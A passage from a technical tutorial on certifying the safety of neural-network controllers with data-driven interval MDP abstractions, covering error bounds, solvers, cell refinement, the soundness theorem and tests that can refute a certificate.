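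Lavaei, Soudjani and colleagues (2022), in *Constructing MDP Abstractions Using Data with Formal Guarantees*, obtain a distance bound from data when the dynamics are unknown. They compare a run x of the real system with a run x̂ of the finite model under the same inputs and the same noise. The comparison uses a stochastic bisimulation function S(x, x̂), which has to satisfy two conditions for constants α > 0 and ψ ≥ 0:

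- α · |x − x̂|² ≤ S(x, x̂), so a small S means that the two states are close.
- The expected value of S after one step is at most S(x, x̂) + ψ.

The probability that the two runs are ever ε or more apart within T steps is then at most

δ = (S(x₀, x̂₀) + ψT) / (αε²).

To use this to bound the probability of staying safe, the engineer shrinks the safe set by ε on every side, computes the finite model's probability of staying in the smaller set, and subtracts δ. Suppose the real car stays within 0.3 metres of the model with probability 0.95. If the model stays within 1.7 metres of the lane centre with probability 0.98, the real car stays in the lane with probability at least 0.93. Here too the loss grows in proportion to the horizon, unless ψ is zero.

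To find S, the researchers fix its general form, for example a weighted sum of squared differences, and choose the weights by convex optimisation. The two conditions must hold for every state, but the data contain only finitely many. The researchers therefore require the conditions to hold with a margin at the sampled states and use Lipschitz constants to extend them to the rest. A further margin covers the error from replacing the expected value with an average over noise samples.

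They tested the method on a simulated jet engine compressor with two state variables and a safe set of [−0.5, 0.5] in each. With 553,559 sampled states, they report that the engine and the finite model stay within 0.7 of each other for five steps, with probability at least 90% and confidence at least 98%. This bound is too loose to establish safety. Shrinking the safe set by 0.7 to allow for the error leaves no states, because even the centre is only 0.5 from the boundary.

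The 90% does not follow from the printed numbers either. The reported function is S = 0.01(x₁ − x̂₁)² + 0.01(x₂ − x̂₂)² + 16, with ψ = 0.047. States near opposite corners of the safe set are about 1.4 apart and have an S of about 16, so the first condition limits α to slightly more than 8. With T = 5 and ε = 0.7, the formula then gives a δ of about 4, which is uninformative as an upper bound because a probability cannot exceed 1.

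The researchers estimated the noise parameters from 100,000 samples, built a finite MDP from these estimates, and used it to compute a controller. They did not give a finite-sample bound on the estimation error. The controller kept the engine in the safe set in all ten simulated runs, but the theorem does not certify that result.

### Comparing the two methods

An error bound for a single model assumes that the largest one-step error occurs everywhere and always affects safety. The interval calculation counts an error only to the extent that it lowers the probability of staying safe. If the adversary moves 0.1 of probability from a successor with value 1 to one with value 0.99, the safety bound falls by only 0.001.

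The difference is large when the probabilities come from data. Lavaei and colleagues also bound the error from replacing intervals with single probabilities by 2 · T · n · ε̄, where n is the number of states and ε̄ the margin around each estimate. For the lane, with five states, 50 steps and the Hoeffding margin of 0.080 from 1,000 samples, the bound is 40. Reducing it to 0.01 would require a margin of 0.00002, or about 16 billion samples per cell by Hoeffding's formula. The paper's sample-size formula, based on Chebyshev's inequality, would require about 125 trillion. Solving the interval model directly needed 64,000 for a guarantee of 0.99. The paper's safety formula subtracts the error bound from the interval model's probability. If that probability is already the worst case over the intervals, the subtraction counts the same uncertainty twice.

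When the distance bound is small, a single model is useful because any ordinary MDP solver can handle it and the same bound serves many finite-horizon requirements. But the bound of Lavaei and colleagues assumes that the system and the model receive the same inputs, and a trained network may choose different inputs at x and x̂. To verify the network, the engineer has to apply the method to the closed loop, where the network is part of the system and no inputs remain.

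### Solvers

The model checkers PRISM and Storm both handle interval models. The manual page PRISM's *Uncertain Models* lists interval Markov chains and interval MDPs, with requirements in linear temporal logic as well as expected rewards. For an interval MDP, the first "min" or "max" in a query applies to the actions and the second to the intervals. If the formula in the query says that the car stays safe, the engineer needs these versions:

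| Quantity | Interval Markov chain | Interval MDP |
|---|---|---|
| lower bound for the trained network | Pmin | Pminmin |
| upper bound for the trained network | Pmax | Pmaxmax |
| lower bound for the best available policy | not applicable | Pmaxmin |

The interval MDP must contain only the actions in the network's action sets if the first two rows are to give useful bounds.

Storm accepts models in the PRISM language, in the exchange format JANI, or as explicit lists of states and transitions. *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm* (Volk, Heck and colleagues, 2026) also shows how to build models in Python and includes interval MDPs in its tutorial. According to the accompanying notebook, Storm's *Step Four*, support for imprecise probabilities is still under development.

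IntervalMDP.jl, the package by Mathiesen and colleagues, is more specialised. It computes reachability probabilities and discounted rewards, and it reads PRISM's explicit files. In a test on 35 models with a horizon of 200 steps, PRISM took 1,235 seconds on the largest model, while IntervalMDP.jl took 372 seconds on a CPU and 30 seconds on a GPU.

The package computes the probability of reaching a set, so an engineer can check safety by making the unsafe set the target. The option names are then misleading, because "Pessimistic" selects the lowest probability of reaching the target, which is the most favorable case when the target is a crash. To get a sound safety bound, the engineer has to choose "Optimistic" and "Maximize", then subtract the result from 1.

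Suilen and colleagues exclude intervals that start at zero from their definition of an interval MDP, because standard methods for unlimited horizons first analyse which transitions are possible and assume that the adversary cannot change this. Models built from counts contain many such intervals. These intervals cause no difficulty for a finite horizon, since the recursion runs for h steps without that analysis.

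## Narrowing bounds that are too wide

A first calculation usually leaves most cells undecided. In the aircraft experiment by Jackson and colleagues, the first partition left 61.1% of the volume undecided. A good controller can still have a low bound. For a car that must rock back and forth to climb out of a valley, Badings and colleagues got a lower bound of 0.055 on the probability of success from 1,000 samples per cell and input, although all 1,000 simulated runs succeeded. With 100,000 samples, the bound was 0.974.

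More data helped there, but it does not always help. The cells may be too coarse, or the interval model may let the adversary combine extremes that no real state produces together.

### Finding the cause

The engineer can separate these losses by recomputing the safety probability from the same recorded transitions:

1. Calculate the sound lower bound as usual.
2. Repeat the calculation with the raw shares M_in/M and M_touch/M as the ends of each interval. The increase is the loss from sampling error, which more data can recover.
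3. Replace the intervals with an average. For each transition recorded from a cell, take the lowest value among the cells that its enclosure touches, then average these values. The further increase is the loss from the interval model.
4. Estimate the safety probability directly from simulated or recorded runs. The remaining difference comes from the size of the cells and enclosures.

Only the first result is a sound bound. Suppose the required level is 0.9 and the four results are 0.31, 0.78, 0.80 and 0.97. Sampling error causes most of the loss, but more data alone would not raise the bound much above 0.78. To reach 0.9, the engineer also needs smaller cells, or voxels if the enclosures are the problem. If the fourth result were 0.85, the controller itself would probably not be safe enough, and no refinement would help.

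For safety over a fixed horizon, the leak formula (β/2)^(h/M) gives a quicker check. In DARSY's two-room temperature benchmark, about 21,300 intervals share a β of 0.001. If the horizon is 15 steps, as in the paper's sample safety specification, the formula gives 0.768, 0.974 and 0.997 for 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 samples. DARSY's bounds were 0.768, 0.973 and 0.997. Sampling error therefore explains nearly all of the loss, and smaller cells would not help.

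### Splitting the cells that matter

If the cells are too coarse, halving the width of every cell multiplies the number of cells by 2ⁿ, where n is the number of state variables. Adaptive splitting refines only the cells that contribute most to the gap between the bounds. The cell with the widest intervals may contribute little, because the car may rarely enter it.

Let V and U be the lower and upper safety bounds, and let μ* be the distribution over next cells that gives U in cell c at step k. The local loss of the cell is

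ℓ_k(c) = Σ μ*(c′) · V_{k+1}(c′) − min over μ in Γ(c) of Σ μ(c′) · V_{k+1}(c′).

This is the part of the gap that arises in c itself, because both terms use the same values for the next cells. Applying the recursion repeatedly shows that the gap at the starting cell equals the sum of all local losses, each multiplied by the probability of being in that cell at that step under μ*. In an invented example with 50 steps from C, the gap of 0.235 divides as follows:

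| Cell | Expected visits | Average loss per visit | Contribution to the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | 30 | 0.001 | 0.030 |
| B | 14.8 | 0.001 | 0.015 |
| D | 5 | 0.030 | 0.150 |
| A | 0.2 | 0.200 | 0.040 |

The engineer should split D first, although a visit to A costs far more.

Splitting a cell may remove only part of its contribution. To estimate the gain from a split, the engineer can sort the cell's recorded transitions by the half they started in and recompute the one-step bound for each half, leaving V_{k+1} unchanged. The gain is approximately the improvement in the bound times the expected number of visits. The engineer can test a split along each axis this way without solving the whole model again, then choose the one with the largest estimated gain.

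Splitting also increases the number of intervals that share the confidence budget. A model with N safe cells and one outside state has up to N(N + 1) intervals. Splitting 50 of 1,000 cells in two raises this limit from about 1.0 million to 1.1 million, which barely changes the number of samples needed per cell. Halving the width of all 1,000 cells in each of four dimensions produces 16 times as many cells and raises the limit to 256 million. At β = 0.05, each cell then needs about a third more samples for the same leak. Since the data influenced the partition, the final bound also needs either fresh data or a budget that covers every round.

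Smaller cells have another statistical cost. If the successors spread evenly over m cells, sampling error lets the adversary move roughly

(z/2) · √(m/M)

of the probability from the better half of these cells to the worse half at each step. Here z is the number of standard deviations that the intervals extend to each side, about 4.6 for an error probability of 0.05/10,000. With 10,000 samples, the adversary can move about 4% of the probability when there are four successors, but 23% when there are 100.

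### Bounds on groups of cells

Splitting can loosen an interval model even with unlimited data. Suppose 80% of the enclosures from a cell lie inside a cell G with safety value 0.95, and 20% lie inside a riskier cell R with value 0.5. The lower bound is 0.8 · 0.95 + 0.2 · 0.5 = 0.86.

If G and R are each cut into quarters and every enclosure covers the point where four quarters meet, each quarter of G gets the interval [0, 0.8] and each quarter of R gets [0, 0.2]. The adversary can then assign 0.2 to every quarter of R, or 0.8 in total. If the quarters keep the old values, the bound falls to 0.8 · 0.5 + 0.2 · 0.95 = 0.59.

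A two-layer interval MDP prevents this by also placing probability intervals on groups of cells, called blocks. Gracia, Laurenti and colleagues used the same remedy for unknown disturbances. If G and R remain as blocks, their total probabilities are still 0.8 and 0.2, and the bound is 0.86 again. The greedy calculation needs only one extra phase. After giving each cell its lower bound, it adds probability to each block, starting with the worst cells, until the block reaches its own lower bound. It then assigns the remaining probability without exceeding the upper bound of any cell or block.

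Blocks do not overlap, so an enclosure that crosses a block boundary can still make the bounds too wide. Gracia and Lahijanian describe a system with six cells in a row and five equally likely reachable sets, where the first set touches cells 1 and 2, the second touches cells 2 and 3, and so on. If cells 4 and 5 are the goal, the system reaches it in one step with probability at least 0.2, because the fourth set lies inside the goal. A plain interval MDP gives a lower bound of 0. A two-layer model with blocks {1, 2}, {3, 4} and {5, 6} also gives 0, because the adversary can put all the probability on cells 2, 3 and 6.

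Multi-interval MDPs allow overlapping groups, such as {4, 5}, and give 0.2. Set-valued MDPs also give 0.2, because the adversary must choose within each reachable set separately. The averaging step in the diagnosis above applies the same rule, treating each recorded transition as a set with probability 1/M.

Gracia and Lahijanian compared the models on systems with known dynamics and noise. One of their tests verifies a fixed controller, a lookup table that has to keep room temperatures in a safe range for 15 steps. With four rooms and 20,737 states, the results were:

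| Model | Average gap between bounds | Building (min) | Solving (min) | Memory (GB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| interval | 0.150 | 0.7 | 1.1 | 0.20 |
| two-layer | 0.150 | 1.2 | 2.0 | 0.21 |
| multi-interval | 0.102 | 39 | 110 | 0.83 |
| set-valued | 0.021 | 0.6 | 6.8 | 0.54 |

The blocks made no visible difference here, but the set-valued model removed most of the gap. Its advantage depends on knowing the exact probability of each region of noise values. Gracia and Lahijanian leave the version for unknown dynamics to future work and suggest that multi-interval models may suit sampled data better.

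DARSY already builds two-layer models from data. In most of its 13 benchmarks, the blocks changed the lower bound by a few percent or less, but in three they made a large difference:

| Benchmark | Interval, 10,000 samples | Two-layer, 10,000 samples | Interval, 100,000 samples | Two-layer, 100,000 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| one room, reaching a goal | 0.000 | 0.251 | 0.000 | 0.738 |
| one room, safety | 0.302 | 0.696 | 0.548 | 0.800 |
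| pendulum, normal noise | 0.000 | 0.146 | 0.622 | 0.743 |
| car in a valley | 0.770 | 0.772 | 0.974 | 0.974 |
| four rooms, safety | 0.958 | 0.959 | 0.995 | 0.995 |

Only the first three benchmarks have untruncated normal noise. This noise spreads the successors over many cells, so small errors in the individual intervals add up. In the pendulum model, each pair of cell and input has about 200 possible successors under normal noise, compared with 43 under bounded noise.

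The extra constraints also slow down solving. For the car in the valley with 100,000 samples, solving on a laptop took 19 minutes instead of 3.4. The block intervals use part of the confidence budget, which lowered the two-room bound with 1,000 samples from 0.768 to 0.767.

### Estimating each coordinate separately

If the noise acts independently on each coordinate, the probability of landing in a grid cell is the product of one probability per axis. In *Data-Driven Factored Abstractions of Stochastic Systems*, Nazeri, Mathiesen and colleagues (2026) estimate only these marginal probabilities. They project each enclosure onto each axis and count how often the projection lies inside or touches each grid interval. The next value of a coordinate may still depend on the whole current state and the input.

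With κ grid intervals per axis, n variables and one action per cell, a full interval MDP stores 2κ^(2n) numbers, while a factored one stores 2nκ^(n+1). For κ = 12, this gives:

| State variables | Full model | Factored model | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 41,472 | 6,912 | 6 times |
| 4 | 860 million | 2.0 million | 432 times |
| 6 | 17.8 trillion | 430 million | 41,472 times |

The saving is smaller in practice, because software can leave out transitions that it treats as impossible.

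Factoring also restricts the adversary. Suppose the next cell is one of four in a two-by-two grid, and two diagonally opposite cells are unsafe. Along each axis, 30% of the enclosures lie wholly on one side of the dividing line, 30% lie wholly on the other, and 40% straddle it. The probability of reaching each cell then lies in [0.3 · 0.3, 0.7 · 0.7], or [0.09, 0.49]. In an interval MDP, the adversary can assign each safe cell a probability of only 0.09, so the lower bound on the probability of reaching a safe cell is 0.18. In the factored model, the adversary picks one probability for the left column and one for the bottom row, both in [0.3, 0.7], which raises the bound to 0.42.

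The exact minimum is harder to find in larger models because the adversary's choices multiply. An easier calculation handles one axis at a time and lets the row probabilities differ between columns. It is still sound, but in this example it gives a lower bound of only 0.30.

Fewer intervals also leave each one a larger share of the confidence budget. For the largest benchmark, the formula by Nazeri and colleagues implies that intervals of the same width need about 27% fewer samples. Their lower bounds on the probability of reaching the goal were:

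| System (variables) | Interval, 1,000 samples | Factored, 1,000 samples | Interval, 25,000 samples | Factored, 25,000 samples | Memory reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| double integrator (2) | 0.901 | 0.918 | 0.996 | 0.997 | 2.9 times |
| pendulum (2) | 0.350 | 0.494 | 0.893 | 0.908 | 4.6 times |
| car in a valley (2) | 0.074 | 0.094 | 0.888 | 0.902 | 2.6 times |
| unicycle (3) | 0.001 | 0.268 | 0.861 | 0.922 | 15.4 times |
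| planar robot (4) | out of memory | 0.502 | out of memory | 0.868 | 23.6 times |

The paper's abstract reports gains of up to 25 percentage points and up to 23 times less memory, slightly less than the largest figures in its tables. The gains shrink as the amount of data grows. The paper compares the time needed to build the models, but not the time needed to solve them. For the unicycle with 25,000 samples, building took 17 minutes instead of 30.

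The independence assumption fails whenever one disturbance affects several coordinates. For example, a random force on a vehicle changes both its position and its speed. In the earlier car-parking experiment, noise in the speed and heading shifts both position coordinates, so the factored method does not apply. A controller that picks its actions at random can also make the coordinates dependent, unless the model treats the action as the adversary's choice.

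Wrongly assuming independence can make the bound unsound. Suppose that a gust pushes the robot into either the lower-left or the upper-right cell, with equal probability, and that only these two cells are unsafe. The robot is certain to fail, but a factored model with exact marginal probabilities of 0.5 gives it a 0.5 probability of staying safe. A change of coordinates can sometimes make the noise independent, but it may also tilt the boundary of the safe set so that a grid no longer matches it exactly. Repeated simulations from a single state can reveal dependence between coordinates, though finding none does not prove independence.

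### Does refinement converge to the true probability?

Finer cells do not always give tighter bounds. In a two-variable test in *Beyond Interval MDPs*, the average gap between the interval model's bounds stayed at 0.064 when the number of states rose from 2,026 to 3,601.

The earlier example of x⁺ = x + noise shows why an interval model may never converge. Suppose the noise is uniform between −1 and 1 and every cell has width w. Under one noise value, the set of a cell's successors almost always straddles two cells, so every lower bound is zero and every upper bound is about twice the true probability. However small w is, the adversary can move half of the probability, putting all of it on the worse half of the successors as if the noise were always negative. With k voxels per cell, the adversary can move only 1/(2k) of the probability, but for a fixed k this share does not shrink with w.

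In a set-valued model, the adversary can only choose between the two cells that each set touches. It can shift a successor by at most about two cell widths, and this maximum shift approaches zero as the cells shrink.

*On the Optimality of Uncertain MDP Abstractions*, by Gracia and Lahijanian, turns this idea into a general condition. For each safe cell and action, they measure the largest Wasserstein distance between two distributions that the adversary may choose. If the maximum of these distances goes to zero as the partition gets finer, then for every finite-horizon requirement in their logic, the lower and upper bounds both converge to the best achievable probability. The convergence is uniform over all starting states, so repeatedly refining the partition and recomputing the bounds narrows the gap between them to any desired size in finite time.

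Set-valued models built from reachable sets provably meet this sufficient condition for convergence. Interval MDPs built the same way lack that guarantee, but they may still converge for a particular system, since it is not known whether the condition is necessary. The theorem allows adaptive splitting as long as the size of every cell eventually shrinks to zero, so it no longer applies if splitting stops in regions that seem unimportant.

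The proof assumes that the engineer knows the dynamics and the noise distribution. It also requires bounded noise, a bounded safe set, dynamics that are Lipschitz in both state and noise, and a bounded probability density for the next state. With a fixed controller, the closed loop has only one action, so the best achievable probability is the probability that controller achieves. The closed loop must then satisfy the same conditions, and a network that switches abruptly between actions generally violates the Lipschitz condition. If the dynamics are unknown, the number of samples per cell must also grow as the cells shrink, or sampling error will keep the bounds apart.

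### The largest models so far

The factored planar robot is the largest of these data-driven models, with four state variables and 810,000 cells. DARSY's largest model has 250,501 states but only two variables. Nazeri and colleagues say that abstraction-based verification from data could not previously handle a four-dimensional system, but DARSY solved the four-dimensional four-room benchmark with 20,736 cells and no factoring. The claim may be true of the robot's grid, for which the full interval MDP needs about 80 GB.

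With nine inputs and 25,000 samples for each cell and input, the robot model required about 182 billion simulated transitions and took 2.3 hours to build. A physical robot generating ten transitions per second would need almost 580 years to produce that many. Verifying a fixed controller would require samples for only one input per cell, which would still take about 64 years.

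## What the result guarantees and how it can mislead

The calculation gives each cell a number, such as 0.95. Whether this number bounds the real safety probability depends on a theorem about the finite model and on conditions that the engineer can only partly check.

### The soundness theorem

Let T(c′ | x) be the true probability that the closed loop moves from state x into cell c′ in one step. Suppose that

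1. all states in the same cell have the same labels, and
2. for every cell c and every state x in c, the probabilities T(c′ | x) over all cells c′ form one of the distributions in Γ(c).

Then, for every starting state and every requirement on the sequence of labels, the real probability of meeting the requirement lies between the lowest and highest probabilities that an adversary can produce in the finite model from the cell containing that state.

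Only the second condition is statistical. If the assumptions about the system and the data hold, this condition is true for at least a fraction 1 − β of data sets, and the theorem then applies without further error.

Jackson and colleagues prove a version for reach-avoid requirements by induction, and the same steps work for safety. At step h, the real value V_h(x) and the model's value V_h(c) are equal, because x has the same label as its cell. Now suppose that V_{k+1}(c′) is at most V_{k+1}(y) for every state y in every cell c′. For a state x in a safe cell c,

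V_k(x) = ∫ V_{k+1}(y) T(dy | x, π(x))
≥ Σ T(c′ | x) · V_{k+1}(c′)
≥ min over μ in Γ(c) of Σ μ(c′) · V_{k+1}(c′) = V_k(c).

The first inequality holds because each successor's value is at least the lower bound for its cell. The second holds because Γ(c) contains the true distribution.

For requirements in general, the proof constructs an adversary that reproduces the real system. Suppose the car has just moved from C to D. Given this history, it might be at 1.1 with probability 0.7 and at 1.8 with probability 0.3, and leave the lane from there with probability 0 and 0.01. The adversary then assigns 0.7 · 0 + 0.3 · 0.01 = 0.003 to the outside. Intervals that contain both 0 and 0.01 also contain 0.003, so the choice is allowed. By averaging like this after every history, the adversary gives each sequence of cells, and so each sequence of labels, its real probability. The engineer never has to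 find this adversary, because a minimum over all adversaries already includes it. (In a factored model, an average of allowed distributions may not be allowed, but the adversary can draw one of them at random instead.)

Synthesis also requires the real system to be able to match every action that the finite model offers, as Nazeri and colleagues explain in their paper on additive noise. Verification does not need this condition because it doesn't compute a policy that must be transferred back to the real system.

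### Why the adversary may choose again at every visit

Suppose there are no gusts, and the car drifts 0.25 metres to the right at every step. Starting from 0.1, it passes through 0.35, 0.60 and 0.85, then reaches 1.10. Its probability of crossing from C to D is 0 for the first three steps and 1 at the fourth, although it starts each of these steps in C. The next cell depends on how long the car has been in C, so the sequence of cells is not a Markov chain.

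An adversary that had to use the same crossing probability p at every step could not reproduce this behavior. The car would then cross at exactly the fourth step with probability p(1 − p)³, which is at most about 0.11. If another vehicle passes at that step and the requirement forbids crossing then, the real car meets the requirement with probability 0, because it always crosses at that step. The fixed adversary would give a lower bound of about 0.89. An adversary that can choose a new probability at each step picks 0, 0, 0 and 1, which gives the correct bound of 0.

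The guarantee can also be wrong for plain safety, though by less in this example. In the invented table at the start, a car at the edge with two steps to go survives with probability 0.87 under gentle steering and 0.88 under hard steering. Suppose the network steers gently in one part of the edge cell and hard in the other, and the car starts in the gentle part. If the car is always in the hard part when it is still at the edge one step later, it survives with probability 0.6 · 1 + 0.3 · 0.88 = 0.864. An adversary that must keep the same probabilities for both visits cannot get below 0.87, so the bound it gives is too high.

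The backward recursion avoids this error because it minimises again at each step. An engineer who draws many Markov chains at random from the intervals and reports the lowest safety probability can still make it, because the true behaviour may not match any of those chains.

### What the number leaves open

Only an upper bound below the required level counts against the controller, so a low lower bound does not show that it is dangerous. Samari and colleagues make the corresponding point about synthesis, that a controller may exist for the real system even if none is found on a sound abstraction.

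That upper bound can be too low when the partition covers only a limited region. Suppose the model covers speeds up to 30 metres per second, and 8% of runs briefly go faster without leaving the lane. The model counts these runs as failures, so its upper bound might be 0.91 when the true probability of staying in the lane is 0.98. To get a valid upper bound on lane-keeping, the engineer has to count every exit from the region as safe unless the car has left the lane. The lower bound gives no information about what the car does outside the region.

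The confidence 1 − β is a lower limit on the probability, over random draws of the data set, that the bound is true. It is not the chance that the next run will be safe. If 1,000 cars use the same network and the same certificate, the bound is either true for all of them or false for all of them, so β = 0.01 does not mean that we should expect ten cars to have a false bound.

Even a correct bound of 0.95 over 50 steps allows one run in 20 to fail. If the true probability is exactly 0.95 and the runs are independent, 100 runs all succeed with probability 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.006. The bound also applies only at the start of the run. If a car that started in C is in D after 30 steps, the bound for the remaining 20 steps is V₃₀(D), which can be much lower than V₀(C).

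The theorem covers only the propositions the engineer wrote down. For example, a car that hits a cyclist still meets the requirement "inside" if it stays within 2 metres of the lane centre at every step.

### False certificates that look valid

If an assumption is false, the solver still returns a number, and its output may look normal. The engineer has to look elsewhere for signs of the false assumption.

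**A Lipschitz bound that is too low** makes the enclosures too small. In the worked example for D, with a closed-loop constant of 0.5, none of the 1,000 enclosures reached outside the lane. If the true constant is 1.5, they should extend 0.75 metres to each side instead of 0.25. The enclosures of the 100 successors beyond 1.25 then reach past 2, and the upper bound on the probability of leaving the lane rises from 0.0128 to about 0.15.

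An engineer cannot replay the same noise on a real machine, as in a simulator, but can compare averages, because the average successors from two offsets also differ by at most L times the distance between the offsets. Suppose that 1,000 transitions from 1.2 and 1,000 from 1.8 have average successors 0.5 metres apart, and the gusts have a standard deviation of 0.2 metres. The standard error of the difference is about 0.009 metres. Even after subtracting three standard errors, the slope is at least 0.79, so a constant of 0.5 is too small. Recomputing the bound with larger constants also helps, because it shows where the bound drops below the required level. If that happens at 0.6, the engineer needs very good evidence for 0.5.

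**A guessed kernel norm** that is too low makes the error bound of a Gaussian process too small. A prediction that misses by more than the bound allows is a sign of this. In the lane example with B = 3, the error bound was at most 0.18 metres throughout D, and the sensor error had a scale of 0.01 metres. If a transition left out of the regression lands 0.3 metres from its prediction, sensor error would have to explain the remaining 0.12 metres, which is 12 times its scale. The norm, the kernel or the noise assumption must then be wrong. Transitions far from the training data are the most informative to test, because the regression relies most on its assumptions there.

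**A guarantee computed from a simulator** covers only the simulator, which may differ from the machine. This applies to the method of Nazeri and colleagues for unknown dynamics, which needs only a black-box simulation model, a feature they present as an advantage. If the probabilities that the machine and the simulator assign to any set of next states differ by at most 0.001 at each step, their safety probabilities over 50 steps differ by at most 0.05. A certified safety probability of 0.95 for the simulator would then support only 0.90 for the machine. A per-step difference of 0.001 is hard to detect, since measuring a probability near 0.5 with a standard error of 0.0005 takes a million transitions.

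Larger differences between the simulator and the machine are easier to find. For each recorded transition of the machine, the engineer can run the simulator many times from the same state and rank the real successor among the simulated ones from left to right. With an accurate simulator, about ten of 1,000 real successors land farther right than 99% of the simulated ones. If 40 do, the simulator underestimates strong gusts from the left. If the engineer can show that the real and simulated successors are always within d metres of each other under the same noise, enlarging every enclosure by d restores the guarantee.

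**Noise that persists over time** violates the independence assumption and can make failures much more frequent without changing how often gusts occur. Suppose gusts fill 1% of all steps. One gust moves the car from C to D, and a second in a row pushes it off the road, while a calm step returns it to C. An engineer who resets the car before every test measures a 1% chance of a gust in both cells and calculates a 0.995 probability of staying on the road for 50 steps. But if each gust continues into the next step with probability 0.8, the true value is 0.918. The car fails about 17 times as often as calculated, and collecting more data in the same way would not reveal the error.

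To check whether the noise is independent from step to step, the engineer subtracts the average successor for each offset from the observed successor, then correlates the remainders of consecutive steps. Over 10,000 steps, independent noise gives a correlation within 0.02 of zero about 95% of the time. In this example, the correlation would be about 0.8. Dependence between consecutive cells is not a reliable sign of dependent noise, because each cell depends on earlier ones even when the noise is independent.

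With **hidden state or a perception system**, the state x alone does not determine what happens next. The controller may also have memory, such as a filter that smooths its steering over several steps. An engineer can test for this by giving the controller the same state after different histories and comparing the outputs.

If a camera estimates the offset, its errors can also change the steering. Jackson and colleagues compute the worst case over all actions, which covers such errors but is usually too pessimistic for a trained network. If the camera is never wrong by more than 0.1 metres, the engineer can compute the action set for D over [0.9, 2.1] instead of [1, 2]. The bound then allows for errors that last many steps, such as those caused by a low sun, provided they are independent of the gust in the same step. The engineer can check whether 0.1 metres is realistic by comparing the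 camera with a more accurate sensor on test runs.

The old data can't show whether **the controller has changed since verification**. Retraining changes it, and so does rounding its weights to run on a cheaper processor. The rounded copy may go straight at an offset where the original steers left. Comparing cryptographic hashes of the deployed and verified files detects any change to the file. If the hashes differ, the engineer can recompute the action sets, and the old bound still holds if every new set lies within the corresponding old one. If the model was built from closed-loop data, the engineer needs new transitions.

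**Changed operating conditions**, such as worn tyres, shift the transition probabilities after data collection. The bound remains valid as long as the probabilities stay within their intervals for every state, such as [0.631, 0.938] for moving from D to C, because the adversary may choose again at every visit. The engineer can monitor this by continuing to count transitions. If the car leaves the lane on 30 of its first 1,000 visits to D, when the upper bound of 0.0128 allows about 13 on average, a count that high would occur by chance less than once in 10,000 times. Anyone who checks repeatedly needs confidence sequences, like those of Kueffner and colleagues, or the monitoring will eventually raise a false alarm.

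### Reusing the data

A bound can be false even when the assumption is true and the formula is correct, if the engineer chooses what to calculate after seeing the data. Suppose the car leaves the lane with probability 0.01 from every state in a cell. The engineer records 1,000 transitions from across the cell and sees about ten exits. She then makes a new cell from the longest stretch without an exit and calculates a 95% upper bound for it.

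If that stretch contains 299 or more samples, the bound is below 0.01 and therefore false. For 299 samples chosen beforehand, the bound would be false with probability 0.99²⁹⁹, or about 5%, which matches the confidence level. But the probability that 1,000 samples contain such a stretch somewhere is about 37%.

Collecting fresh transitions from the new cells solves the problem, because those transitions had no influence on the cuts. Alternatively, the engineer can set aside part of β for every cut she might make. If she may halve a cell up to five times, there are 63 possible pieces, including the cell itself. Allowing the same freedom for the successor cells multiplies the number of intervals by up to 63², or 3,969. If β starts at 0.05/10,000 per interval, ln(2/β) grows from 12.9 to 21.2, so each piece needs about 64% more samples for the same leak. The engineer can then split cells in response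 to the data without invalidating the confidence, provided she uses only these possible pieces and fixes the number of samples in advance.

The stated confidence may also not hold for a controller chosen from several candidates. Suppose an engineer builds a separate closed-loop model for each of 20 trained networks, each with 95% confidence, and deploys the network with the highest bound. If the data sets are independent, the probability that at least one bound is false can be as high as 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%, and choosing the highest bound makes it more likely that the engineer selects a false one.

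For a guarantee of 0.99 over 50 steps, the leak formula required 64,000 samples per cell. There are three ways to keep the overall confidence at 95%:

| Procedure | Samples per cell |
|---|---|
| divide β by 20 and certify every network | 20 · 79,000 = 1,580,000 |
| compare the networks with 5,000 samples each, then certify the winner with fresh data | 20 · 5,000 + 64,000 = 164,000 |
| sample three steering inputs once and use each network's action sets | 3 · 64,000 = 192,000 |

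The last row applies when the networks choose from three inputs and the model still has at most 10,000 intervals. It is slightly more demanding than testing only the winner, but it also covers networks that the engineer trains later. Nazeri and colleagues give the reason in their paper on factored models. Whenever every interval is correct, their guarantee holds for all policies of the finite model, so choosing a policy with the same data does not lower the confidence. The same argument covers networks through their action sets. It fails if the choice also determines which intervals go into the model, as in the car-parking experiment, where one of 121 inputs was selected for each voxel.

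### Tests that can refute a certificate

Three tests work for almost any certificate and need no knowledge of how the engineer computed it, apart from the intervals in the second.

1. Run the controller 200 times from one starting state and count the failures. If the true safety probability were at least 0.95, there would be 19 or more failures in fewer than 1% of such tests.
2. Place the car at one exact offset, let it take a single step, and repeat this 1,000 times. The share that lands in each cell should agree with the interval, up to sampling error. The corners of cells near the unsafe set are the best places to start, because the interval has to cover them as well as the centre.
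3. Apply the whole procedure to a similar system whose safety probability is known, using 100 independent data sets. At 95% confidence, about five bounds at most should exceed the true value, and 12 or more would be strong evidence of an error in the method or the code.

The first test checks the final claim, and the second checks the condition behind it. An interval can be false while the final bound is still true, because conservative estimates elsewhere offset the error. The bound may then pass the first test, but if the engineer retrains the network or extends the horizon, the same intervals may give a false bound. Only the third test checks the stated confidence, but it can't show whether the assumptions hold for the real machine.

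The starting state also matters, because the bound applies to every state in the cell and 200 safe runs from 1.5 provide little evidence about 1.99. An optimiser can search for the starting state with the most failures, but the failure rate it finds tends to be too high by chance, as does the best of 20 bounds. A fair test needs new runs from the state it found.

Published comparisons are usually less demanding than these tests. Katz and colleagues found no violation of their failure bounds in simulation. Badings and colleagues' drone experiment was more demanding because it also varied the mass. Jackson and colleagues' comparison with known equations resembles the third test, but it used only three data sets, too few to check a confidence level.

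Nazeri and colleagues ran their parking controller 100 times but did not compare a failure rate from those runs with the certified bound. Even with no failures in 100 runs from one starting state, the failure probability could still be as high as about 3% at 95% confidence. Their paper on additive noise shows simulated runs of a car whose lower bound on the probability of success was 0.572. A controller that succeeds in 60% of its runs would satisfy such a loose bound, so successful runs are weak evidence that the intervals are right.

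## When another verification method answers better

The simplest alternative to an abstraction is to run the controller from start to finish many times and count the failures. This requires no cells or Lipschitz bound, and often far less data, but the results apply only to the kind of run tested.

### Counting failed runs

Let p be the probability that a 50-step run leaves the lane. If the runs are independent, N of them all stay in the lane with probability (1 − p)^N. If p were 0.01 or more, this would be at most 0.99^N. For that to be at most 0.05, the engineer needs

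N ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1.

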